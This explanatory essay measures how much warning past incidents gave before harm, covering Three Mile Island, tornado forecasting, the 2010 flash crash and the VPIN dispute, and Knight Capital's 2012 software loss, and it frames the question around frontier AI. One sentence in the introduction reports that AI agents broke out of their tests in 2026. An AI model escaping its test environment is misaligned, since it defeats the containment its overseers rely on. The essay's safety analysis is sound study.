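# How much warning past software and AI incidents gave before harm, and what that means for frontier AI

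## What warning time is and how it is measured

Warning time is the interval between the first sign that something is going wrong and the start of the harm. Its length determines which defences can work. Engineers with a day's notice can call a regulator and test a repair before installing it, but if they have two seconds, the only useful defence is a circuit breaker. This is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measurement passes a set limit.

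How much warning people get has become a practical question for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because incident-reporting duties and emergency plans depend on somebody learning of trouble early enough to act. Frontier AI is too new to have a long accident record that could show whether this happens. Older technology has such a record, which includes stock-market crashes, cascading power failures, computer worms and the slower harms of social-media feeds. Chatbot incidents have begun to add to it, and AI agents that broke out of their tests added more in 2026. Agents are models that carry out a task through many actions of their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

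### Six points on one timeline

Comparing such different events takes a common timeline. It has six points:

1. A fault or weakness enters the system.
2. The first observable signal of trouble appears.
3. Someone able to act understands the signal.
4. Harm begins.
5. Those responsible discover the harm.
6. Someone contains it.

In many accidents, nobody understands the signal until harm is under way, and sometimes the harm is the first signal.

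An invented case shows the intervals between these points. At 9:00 a technician installs a faulty update in the software that cools a food warehouse. The logged temperature starts to drift at 10:00, and at 10:30 a supervisor reads the log and understands what is happening. Food begins to spoil at 10:50. Staff find the first spoiled crates at 11:05, and the supervisor gets the cooling running again at 11:15.

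| Interval | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | Fault enters the system | First observable signal | 60 min |
| Available warning | First observable signal, noticed or not | Harm begins | 50 min |
| Recognised warning | Someone able to act understands the signal | Harm begins | 20 min |
| Response time | Someone able to act understands the signal | Effective containment | 45 min |
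| Detection lag | Harm begins | Those responsible discover it | 15 min |

Response time includes the time people spend deciding. Recognised warning is negative if the harm came before people recognised the warning. The margin is recognised warning minus response time, and people can prevent the harm only if the margin is positive. In the warehouse, the margin is 20 − 45, or −25 minutes.

A little algebra shows the limits of that number. Write R for the moment of recognition, H for the start of harm and C for containment. The margin is then (H − R) − (C − R), which is just H − C. It is negative in any case where containment came after the harm began, so for past accidents its sign is no news. The more useful comparison sets response time against *available* warning. Had the supervisor understood the log at 10:00, the same 45-minute response would have ended at 10:45, five minutes before the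 food began to spoil. Better detection alone could have saved it, barely. Had the repair needed an hour, no amount of watching the log would have helped, and the warehouse would have needed a faster remedy. (This supposes that people respond as briskly to a faint early signal as to an obvious late one, which is generous.)

Recognised warning starts only when a signal reaches someone able to act on it. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) gives the example of undertakers, who can notice unusual patterns in mortality before government departments do. An undertaker's suspicion is evidence that a signal was available, but it doesn't count as recognised warning until it reaches someone with the power to investigate.

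### Why a single lead time misleads

Accounts of accidents often give a single figure for "lead time", which depends heavily on the start and end points the writer chose. The end point can be hard to date when harm builds gradually. A power cut starts at a definite minute, but if a social-media feed slowly worsens teenagers' health, an investigator could date the harm from the first complaint or the first death, which might be years apart.

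The starting point is usually the bigger problem, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators cut back the emergency supply because one set of readings suggested the reactor had too much water, and the core suffered serious damage. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes the earlier warnings. Valves of this type had already failed at least eleven times at other plants. One of those failures, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977, was a precursor in the strict sense, meaning an earlier, smaller event with the same cause. The operators there also cut back the emergency supply, but their reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and they found the fault before it damaged the core.

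An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactors, investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to alert every plant with the same equipment. His superiors backed him. The memo stalled for months in the customer-service division, until a manager answered a colleague's question about it at the water cooler with something like "it's okay, no problem". Separately, an engineer at another utility had described the dangerous sequence in a report that reached the federal regulator in November 1977.

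The warning time was about eighteen months counting from Davis-Besse, about sixteen months counting from the report to the regulator, and only hours counting from the alarms in the control room.

Hindsight bias favours longer estimates of warning time, because people who know how something turned out tend to see it as more predictable than it was. Perrow objects to this bias throughout much of his article. American utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. On the day of the accident, so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off. An investigator who knows the outcome can go back through the reports and pick out the one that mattered, but nobody had that knowledge in 1978.

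A signal belongs on the timeline only if a competent person could have distinguished it from noise using the information available at the time. The best evidence is a document that predates the harm and names the danger. The Babcock & Wilcox memo easily meets this standard. A brief pressure spike during the accident is harder to classify. The operators dismissed it as an instrument fault, which was reasonable enough because other instruments were faulty, but a Senate investigation found that at least one person had read it correctly.

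### Turner and Perrow on advance warning

The problem of dating signals follows from an older dispute over whether disasters give usable warning at all. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, thought they generally do. His *Man-made Disasters* (1978) drew on official inquiries into British accidents and disasters over eleven years. Turner described an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which people miss or misread a growing number of events that contradict their organisation's beliefs about its hazards. His central question, quoted in the essay *Disaster Incubation*, was "What stops people from acquiring and using appropriate advance warning information". He attributed much of the problem to rigid beliefs. Turner also distinguished between failing to perceive a warning and failing to respond to it. In a passage quoted in the article *Barry Turner*, he wrote that an incident caused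 only by a poor response to a recognised warning is more likely to count as an accident than as a disaster.

Turner's theory predicts that the available warning on the timeline will be long and the recognised warning short. The gap comes from people's habitual beliefs and from who talks to whom, so an organisation can in principle reduce it.

Perrow took a gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classed technologies by how complex the interactions among their parts are and by how tightly the parts are coupled, meaning how fast a disturbance in one reaches the rest. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand as they happen. Tight coupling can also leave very little time to respond. By Perrow's account, the steam generators in the Three Mile Island design could boil dry in two or three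 minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in rival designs. Extra alarms and safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

If this view is right, recognised warning time will be close to zero, or negative, however many alarms designers install. Investigators would also have partly constructed the long periods of available warning in official reports.

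Three Mile Island does not settle the disagreement between Perrow and Turner. Perrow insists that the accident was not preventable, but his own article describes a memo that identified the operators' mistake more than a year earlier, which looks more like Turner's incubation. His best reply is that the memo's advice was not obviously right. Some of the company's experts feared that following it would cause a different kind of damage. When another plant followed the new instructions several months after the accident, they proved dangerous and were revised to be closer to the old ones.

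Turner could have accepted Perrow's explanation of why the memo stalled. The parts inside a plant are tightly coupled, but the plants, the manufacturer and the regulator are only loosely connected to one another, and "loose coupling muffles warnings". So the two theories may each be right about a different part of the same case, Turner's about the months when a memo sits in an office and Perrow's about the hours in the control room.

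### How tornado forecasters score their warnings

Weather forecasters keep a running score of their warnings, good and bad, which neither sociologist had. The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to slides by its director, Ken Graham (2026). *Tornadoes* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, describes the Weather Service's two tiers of alert. A *watch* means that conditions favour tornadoes, and forecasters aim to issue it at least two hours before the first one. A *warning* means that somebody has seen a tornado or that radar indicates one.

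The National Weather Service judges its tornado warnings on mean lead time, false alarm ratio and the share of tornadoes it detects. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) defines these measures. To calculate mean lead time, analysts divide each tornado's life into one-minute segments. A segment's lead time is the time from when the warning was issued to that minute, or zero if no warning covered it. Analysts average the segments for each tornado, then average the results across all tornadoes in a year. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed.

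The table shows the current goals beside figures for 2005 and 2020. The 2005 figures come from the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006), and the 2020 figures come from a later article, *How to improve tornado warnings at the National Weather Service*.

| | Mean lead time | Detection | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2005 | 13 min | 75% | 77% |
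| 2020 | 8.6 min | 61.2% | 70% |
| Current goal | at least 13 min | at least 72% | at most 71% |

The two years are not strictly comparable, because the service changed its method in fiscal 2008, but the direction is clear. Bewley and colleagues, whose data run to fiscal 2022, found that the service had missed its goals for lead time and detection since 2011 but had met its false-alarm goal in nine years out of twelve. Alan Gerard, who used to work for the service's parent agency, shows in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026) that misses were continuing in October 2026. He points to a storm near San Mateo, New Mexico, where radar showed a clear signature of tornado debris and no warning was in force. Debris means that the tornado is already on the ground, so reading that signal promptly would have shortened the detection lag but given no warning before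 touchdown.

A forecaster can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but waiting shortens the lead time, and this trade-off gets worse as the harm gets rarer. Forecasters may have started waiting longer after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause of the decline, but they cite *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) for evidence consistent with forecasters having raised their threshold. It is not clear that the public wanted this. In its results for fiscal 2005, the National Weather Service noted that emergency managers and the media, when surveyed, found more false alarms "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and better detection.

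Even with an agreed formula and a damage survey after the event, the "lead time" of a tornado warning is ambiguous. On 13 December 2022 a tornado near Dallas stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after touchdown. People where it touched down had no warning, but the official method gives a lead time of 2.65 minutes because people further along the track did have some. (Scoring the 17 minute marks from 0 to 16 reproduces the figure. The first seven score zero and the other ten score 0 to 9, which adds up to 45, and 45 divided by 17 is 2.65.) Bewley and colleagues calculate that this method adds 0.85 minutes, or 12 percent, to the national average, which implies an official mean of roughly 8 minutes since 2017. Yet in the same month as their evaluation, a document from Senator Cantwell's office (2025) put normal lead times at 13 to 19 minutes. The average also doesn't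 show that, since 2008, the service has met its 13-minute goal for the most destructive tornadoes.

None of these figures measures whether the warning arrived. In August 2026, a software fault delayed weather warnings by up to 20 minutes on every channel except the government's own weather radio, according to Talk Radio 1190's *Weather Warnings Delayed By Software Glitch Amid Deadly Midwest Storms* (2026). Twenty minutes is twice the average tornado lead time, but such a delay would not change the official score, which counts from when a warning is issued.

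### Which incidents can go on the timeline

Software has no equivalent of the damage survey. An incident can go on the six-point timeline only if someone with access to the logs, messages or witnesses has already dated the points. In practice, those dates come from an official inquiry, a court record or a technical post-mortem (the engineers' own written account of a failure). The flash crash of 2010 and the North American blackout of 2003 qualify because both had official inquiries. Many incidents that companies settled quietly have to be left out.

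The rule has a drawback, since inquiries follow famous disasters and seldom near misses, the events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Inquiries also work backwards from a harm, so they can find the warnings that people ignored before it, but investigators have no reason to count similar warnings that were not followed by harm. Without that count, nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio.

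## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than five percent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss by about 3:00 p.m. The fall started in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trade on an electronic exchange in Chicago. The exchange records the time of every trade, so most of the crash is easy to place on the six-point timeline, but economists have argued ever since about the first signal.

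### From the first sale to the recovery

The fullest account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates share trading. They released their final findings on 30 September 2010. All times below are Eastern.

Prices had already been falling that day on fears about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. It used a program that aimed to sell nine percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company, handled partly by human traders, had taken more than five hours.

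Tying the sale to volume created a feedback loop. Many of the buyers were high-frequency trading firms, which use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try never to hold much. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) puts these firms at about 2 percent of the firms trading in US markets and over 70 percent of share volume. When they resold contracts to one another, volume rose and the program sold faster. If they passed 20,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, the program would try to sell another 1,800 in the next, although no new investor had appeared to buy them.

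At about 2:41 p.m., the high-frequency trading firms began selling to reduce their holdings, and the price fell about 3 percent in the next few minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those fifteen seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's circuit breaker stopped trading. It is designed to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Trading reopened at 1,056.75, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company. Within three minutes the price had climbed to 1,097, a gain of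 3.8 percent. It recovered even though the mutual-fund company's program was still running and had more than half its contracts left to sell.

The pause covered only futures. Many firms had stopped offering to buy or sell individual shares, and some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, a remedy available in few other kinds of accident.

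| Point on the timeline | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault enters | 2:32 | Selling program starts with no price limit |
| 2. First observable signal | 2:41, or earlier (disputed) | Futures price starts to fall steeply |
| 3. Recognition | 2:45:28 | Exchange software trips |
| 4. Harm begins | 2:41 | Investors start selling at sharply reduced prices |
| 5. Discovery | Almost at once | Losses appear on trading screens |
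| 6. Containment | 2:45:33 for futures, about 3:00 for shares | Trading resumes and prices recover |

Two of these entries are generous. The underlying weakness was much older than the sale at 2:32, because fast firms had long been free to leave the market whenever they liked. The recognition at 2:45:28 was a program comparing a number with a limit, not a person noticing a problem. Even so, recognised warning comes out at about minus four and a half minutes, and the margin for the futures market is only five seconds worse. People conferring by telephone could not have responded that quickly.

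If the first signal was the steep fall at 2:41, the available warning was zero. Counting from the start of the sale would make it nine minutes, but E-mini trading is anonymous, so other traders could not have known that 75,000 contracts would be sold.

Explaining the crash took far longer than noticing it. Two weeks afterwards, Duffy told senators that the exchange's review had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. It took the authorities five years to publicly name Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

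### VPIN and the claim of a two-hour warning

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* that there had been a signal hours before 2:41. Such a signal would put the crash much closer to the long-incubated disasters that Turner described. Their measure, VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), estimates how one-sided trading has become.

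The idea behind it concerns market makers, the firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and profit from the small gap between the two prices. If sellers know something a market maker doesn't, it buys just before the price falls and loses money. A market maker that loses enough to this "toxic" trading will withdraw. One-sided trading should therefore appear before market makers stop buying.

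To calculate VPIN, analysts first divide trading into "buckets" of equal volume V, however long each takes to fill. Readings then arrive faster when the market is busier: 6 May produced 137 of them, against a daily average of 50. For each bucket the analysts estimate how much of the volume came from eager buyers (Vᴮ) and how much from eager sellers (Vˢ). VPIN is the average imbalance over the last n buckets, as a share of their volume:

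VPIN = Σ |Vˢ − Vᴮ| / (n × V)

Easley and colleagues set V, the volume in each bucket, at one-fiftieth of an average day's volume and n, the number of buckets, at 50, so each reading covers about an average day's trading. An invented example with three buckets of 1,000 contracts shows the arithmetic.

| Bucket | Bought | Sold | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 400 |
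| 3 | 100 | 900 | 800 |

The imbalances add up to 1,400, and dividing by 3,000 gives a VPIN of 0.47. VPIN ranges from 0 for perfectly balanced trading to 1 for entirely one-sided trading.

In a passage that Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, quote from the original article, VPIN was in the top tenth of its readings by 11:55 a.m. on the day of the crash and in the top twentieth by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30 it had reached its highest level in the history of the contract. López de Prado told Bloomberg that it could have anticipated a high probability of such an event "two hours in advance". If so, the available warning was between two and three hours, enough for a regulator to call the exchange and slow trading down. (The three economists had applied for a patent on VPIN and disclosed a financial interest in it, which is a reason to want tests by other people.)

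Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from the exchange's full record of trades and could not reproduce the record high. Just before the crash VPIN stood at about 0.53, and it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or roughly one trading day a month. It reached its all-time high after 3:00 p.m., when the crash was over. Because readings depend somewhat on where the first bucket starts, they repeated the calculation for that day from 400 starting points, and none produced a historical high before the crash.

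In their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". They also called isolated higher readings irrelevant because, they said, VPIN had stayed above its 99 percent level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko could not confirm this claim either. By their figures, the original version of VPIN was at about its 95 percent level at 1:30 p.m., and a newer version was at only its 79 percent level.

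The percentages are also less impressive than they sound. With fifty readings a day, a level that only one reading in a hundred exceeds could turn up every other day. Andersen and Bondarenko therefore counted days instead of readings, using the newer version:

| Alarm level (share of readings below it) | Share of days with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 16.2% |
| 95% | 8.4% |
| 99% | 3.1% |

VPIN's inventors had suggested, as an example, that regulators could temporarily halt the market when VPIN reached the 90 percent level. On these figures, that rule would halt the market on about forty days a year.

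The false alarm ratio used in tornado forecasting, which is the share of alarms that prove false, leads to the same conclusion. If the alarm had been set at the level VPIN reached by 2:30 p.m., and only the flash crash counted as a hit, 26 of 27 alarms would have been false, or 96 percent. For the newer version, it would have been 49 of 50. The Weather Service's ratio is around 70 percent. This test favors VPIN, because nobody could have known beforehand where to set the alarm. Some of the alarms counted as false may have come before real trouble of another kind, since the earlier days include the financial crisis of 2008. But an official deciding whether to halt the national stock market needs to know which kind of trouble is coming.

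### Why the measure rose at all

To calculate VPIN, analysts must separate trades initiated by buyers from those initiated by sellers, and the result depends heavily on how they do this. The original version counted all the volume in each one-minute interval as buying if the price rose over that minute and as selling if it fell.

Andersen and Bondarenko use one bucket of 1,000 contracts to show the problem with this. They keep the trades and their order the same and change only the speed of trading.

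| Speed of trading | Minutes with trades in the bucket | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 0.40 |
| Three times | 2 | 0 |
| Four times | 2 | 0.60 |
| Five times | 2 | 0.80 |
| Six times | 1 | 1 |

When a bucket of trades takes six minutes to fill, three minutes of buying cancel three minutes of selling. If the same trades happen six times as fast, they all fall within one minute, and if the price drops in that minute, the whole bucket counts as selling. VPIN therefore tends to rise whenever trading speeds up. On 6 May, from 2:40 to 2:55 p.m., each bucket filled in less than a minute, which pushed its score towards 1 whatever the true balance of buying and selling.

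In their 2012 article, Easley and colleagues used a different method, bulk volume classification, which divides each minute's volume according to how far the price moved compared with its usual movement. Half the volume counts as buying if the price didn't change, 16 percent if it fell by one standard deviation, and about 2 percent if it fell by two. This removes the crude all-or-nothing labels, but when a bucket fills within a minute, its imbalance depends only on the size of the price move, not on who started the trades. In that case, falls of one and two standard deviations give imbalances of 0.68 and 0.95.

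Large price moves tend to follow large price moves, so a measure built from recent moves will forecast volatility even if it contains no information about toxic trading. When Andersen and Bondarenko allowed for current volume and volatility, VPIN added nothing to the forecast. They also compared it with the VIX, a public index of the share-price swings that options traders expect. At 2:00 p.m. on the day of the crash, the newer VPIN was at about its 80 percent level, while the VIX, measured against its own average over the past month, was close to 99 percent. They don't propose the VIX as a crash alarm, and anyone using it as one would also need to count its false alarms. But the comparison does show that VPIN was not picking up something that ordinary gauges had missed.

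The main question is therefore whether bulk classification is better than labelling trades one at a time. When trades were labelled individually, VPIN rose less sharply before the crash and dropped to unusually low levels straight after it. Easley and colleagues thought this drop was implausible, because the market was rising by more than 4 percent at the time and buying and selling volume could hardly have been balanced. They suspected that some trades had been labelled incorrectly.

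*Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) used more than five years of records showing the best offers to buy and sell immediately before each trade. For nearly every trade, these records show whether the buyer or the seller started it. Checked against them, a simple rule applied to individual trades was more accurate than bulk classification. When VPIN was calculated from the accurate labels, high readings tended to be followed by *lower* volatility, whereas a useful warning signal would precede higher volatility. The published version, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2015), concluded that VPIN was unsuitable for signalling turbulence.

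Abad, Massot and Pascual (2018) reached a similar conclusion about individual shares in *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers*. They found that high VPIN readings rarely signalled an abnormal shortage of buyers and sellers, and only very occasionally came before price moves large enough to halt trading. WatersTechnology's *Brownouts Over Blackouts* describes some contrary evidence from a supercomputer study in which two models, given data up to and including 6 May, strongly indicated an approaching crash. But testing models on a known crash can only show whether they would have flagged it, not how often they would raise false alarms.

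The later literature mostly supports Andersen and Bondarenko. VPIN was high before the crash, but it was also high on many other days, so acting on it would have meant repeatedly halting the market for nothing. A more interesting candidate for an early signal appears in their data when buying and selling imbalances are allowed to cancel over time, which VPIN prevents. On this measure, selling increasingly outweighed buying from about 1:00 p.m., with a sharp jump just after 2:00. Andersen and Bondarenko say the jump could look like a forewarning in retrospect, but they did not test whether such jumps predict crashes. Until somebody does, 2:41 remains the best entry for the first signal.

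### Circuit breakers after 2010

In 2010, American exchanges had a market-wide circuit breaker, introduced after the crash of October 1987. It did not trip on 6 May because its lowest trigger was a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow was down about 9 percent at its worst. The exchanges had no common rule for halting trading in individual shares.

In June 2010 the exchanges began a trial that paused trading for five minutes in any large company's share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced this with "limit up–limit down", which forbids trades outside a moving band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies the band is normally 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The exchanges also tightened the market-wide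 rule. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for fifteen minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another fifteen, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

These rules don't require predicting anything or knowing why the price is moving, so they suit an accident with no recognised warning. López de Prado complained in the same Bloomberg interview that a circuit breaker stops the infection only after it has spread. That is true, but going by the evidence about VPIN, there was no earlier point at which to intervene.

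It is harder to show that the pauses calm trading. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of the trial rule, found a massive surge in volume, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices around the moves that triggered a halt, followed by a gradual return to normal. But a share that has just jumped 10 percent might well settle down without a pause.

The new rules caused problems on the morning of 24 August 2015. American shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares plunged, and the exchanges halted individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times that day. Some of the halts made matters worse, especially for exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With shares in the basket halted, they could not tell what the basket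 was worth, so many stopped making these trades. The fund's price then fell until it triggered a halt in the fund too. If the fund reopened too low, its price could rise to the upper limit of its band as it recovered and trigger another halt. Each halt followed a sensible rule for one share in trouble, but the rule's designers had not allowed for hundreds of related halts at once, which fits the pattern Perrow described. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

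The market-wide circuit breaker was tested in March 2020, as investors took in the scale of the coronavirus pandemic. It halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time at the 7 percent level and never at the 13 percent level. On three of those days the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. These further falls are only a weak criticism of the breaker. In 2010 buyers had disappeared briefly and needed a few seconds to return, whereas in 2020 investors were selling because of real news, which a fifteen-minute halt could not change.

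According to Markets Media, researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, studied market-wide halts and found evidence inconsistent with the "magnet effect". This is the common worry that traders who see a halt approaching will rush to sell before it and so bring it about. The researchers also found that firms that supply offers to buy and sell became more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

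All these circuit breakers respond to price moves, so they give little protection against a malfunction that does damage without moving most prices very far. In August 2012, a fault of that kind ran for 45 minutes at Knight Capital, a large trading firm.

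## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in August 2012

Knight Capital, based in Jersey City, handled about ten percent of all trading in listed American shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Times are again Eastern.

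### A retired routine on the eighth server

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program that day for orders from small investors, and Knight had written code to take part. The code was for SMARS, the software that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges.

Knight intended the new code to replace a routine called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if anything switched it on.

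The new code also reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the code for the exchange's program. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. Installing it gradually exposed no problems because the exchange's program had not started. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check.

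When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than ten percent.

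The loss was larger than the firm's revenue for the previous quarter, which was $289 million according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival, helped rescue the firm and merged with it in 2013.

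### Ninety-seven unread emails

Before the market opened at 9:30, SMARS began processing orders for the new program that were meant for pre-market trading. The first signal came at about 8:01, when an internal system began sending automatic emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the opening it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff, all caused by the missing code. Nobody acted on the emails before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

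These emails reached Knight's staff early enough to be useful, but nobody was assigned to read them, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight had not designed them as alerts. An alert, unlike a message that only records an event, goes to a particular person on duty, who has to respond within a set time and has some idea what to do.

It is less certain that a reader would have understood the emails. The engineer John Allspaw's essay *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) asks questions that the SEC left open, including whether the system had sent such emails before, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether they contained enough detail to act on. Allspaw also asks whether the SEC's paragraph would read differently if there had been one email, or 10,000. If Knight's staff normally received none, 97 would have stood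 out, but people who get thousands of routine error notices could easily miss 97 more. The wording cannot have helped, because Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier and a reader might have taken "Power Peg disabled" as good news.

The emails still belong on the timeline, though they are weaker evidence than the memo written before Three Mile Island. They concerned the router Knight had just changed, and they were sent on the first day of the program the change was made for. An engineer who wondered why an unused routine was producing errors would have had only a few places to look. But nobody has published how many such emails were sent on ordinary mornings, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

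### The intervals and the cost per minute

People noticed the trouble soon after the market opened. Senior staff saw positions piling up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). They had to call several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

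| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | Technician misses a server, 27 July or later | First email, 8:01 on 1 August | Up to 5 days |
| Available warning | First email, 8:01 | Market opens, 9:30 | 89 min |
| Recognised warning | Staff or exchange notice, 9:30 to 9:35 | Market opens, 9:30 | 0 to −5 min |
| Detection lag | Market opens, 9:30 | Staff or exchange notice, 9:30 to 9:35 | 0 to 5 min |
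| Response time | Staff or exchange notice, 9:30 to 9:35 | Orders stop, about 10:15 | 40 to 45 min |

The margin is −45 minutes. The latent period is five days, or seven years if the fault is dated from the untested change of 2005.

The recognition time of 9:35 is a generous estimate, because people knew then that something was wrong but not what it was. The 33 Account held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. If recognition were counted from when they understood the cause, the recognised warning would be worse and the response time shorter, but the margin would not change.

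The timing is much more encouraging, because Knight had 89 minutes of warning before the market opened and took at most 45 minutes to stop the orders. Someone who understood an email as late as 8:45 could have responded just as slowly and still finished by the opening. Better recognition of the warning could therefore have prevented the loss, even without a faster response. In the flash crash, there was probably no such interval.

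Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The true rate varied. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, compared trading volume on the exchange that morning with the average for the previous seven days. It was 12 percent higher in the first minute and 116 percent higher by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the average, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. The first five minutes would have cost about $50 million at the average rate and probably cost much less, so stopping when the exchange first called would have saved most of the money. (The final loss also depended on the prices Knight could get when it disposed of the shares.)

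### A repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through an incident like this. Its technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight servers now had the fault.

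Removing the new code was a natural thing to try, since going back to the last working version is one of the first things engineers do when a change goes wrong. Allspaw makes this point against the SEC, whose account he reads as implying that the choice was surprising. Going back normally works because it restores conditions known to be safe. Here it restored the old software, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which Knight had stopped using when it retired Power Peg and started using again on 1 August.

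The team acted quickly on a wrong diagnosis. It removed the new code, but the actual problem was that one server lacked that code. Knight was losing $10 million a minute and could not afford to investigate while still trading. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have worked whatever the cause, so the team could have done that first and looked for the fault afterward.

The time before the opening was valuable partly because mistakes made then would have lost the firm little money. If the team had tried the same repair at 8:15, the result would presumably have been more error emails instead of millions of trades, and the team would have had another hour to work out why.

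As a market maker, however, Knight was less free to stop trading than other fast traders. Fortune (2012) reported that market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error, whereas other fast traders can switch off whenever they like. The exception surely covered Knight that morning, but someone had to decide that it applied.

Allspaw (2019) calls this kind of choice a "sacrifice decision", in which people accept a definite loss to avoid a worse one. He compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. Commentators criticized the halt, though they had earlier criticized Knight for failing to stop. Allspaw and three colleagues wrote to The New York Times to praise the halt, but the newspaper instead published a piece headed "The Bumbling and Irrelevant New York Stock Exchange".

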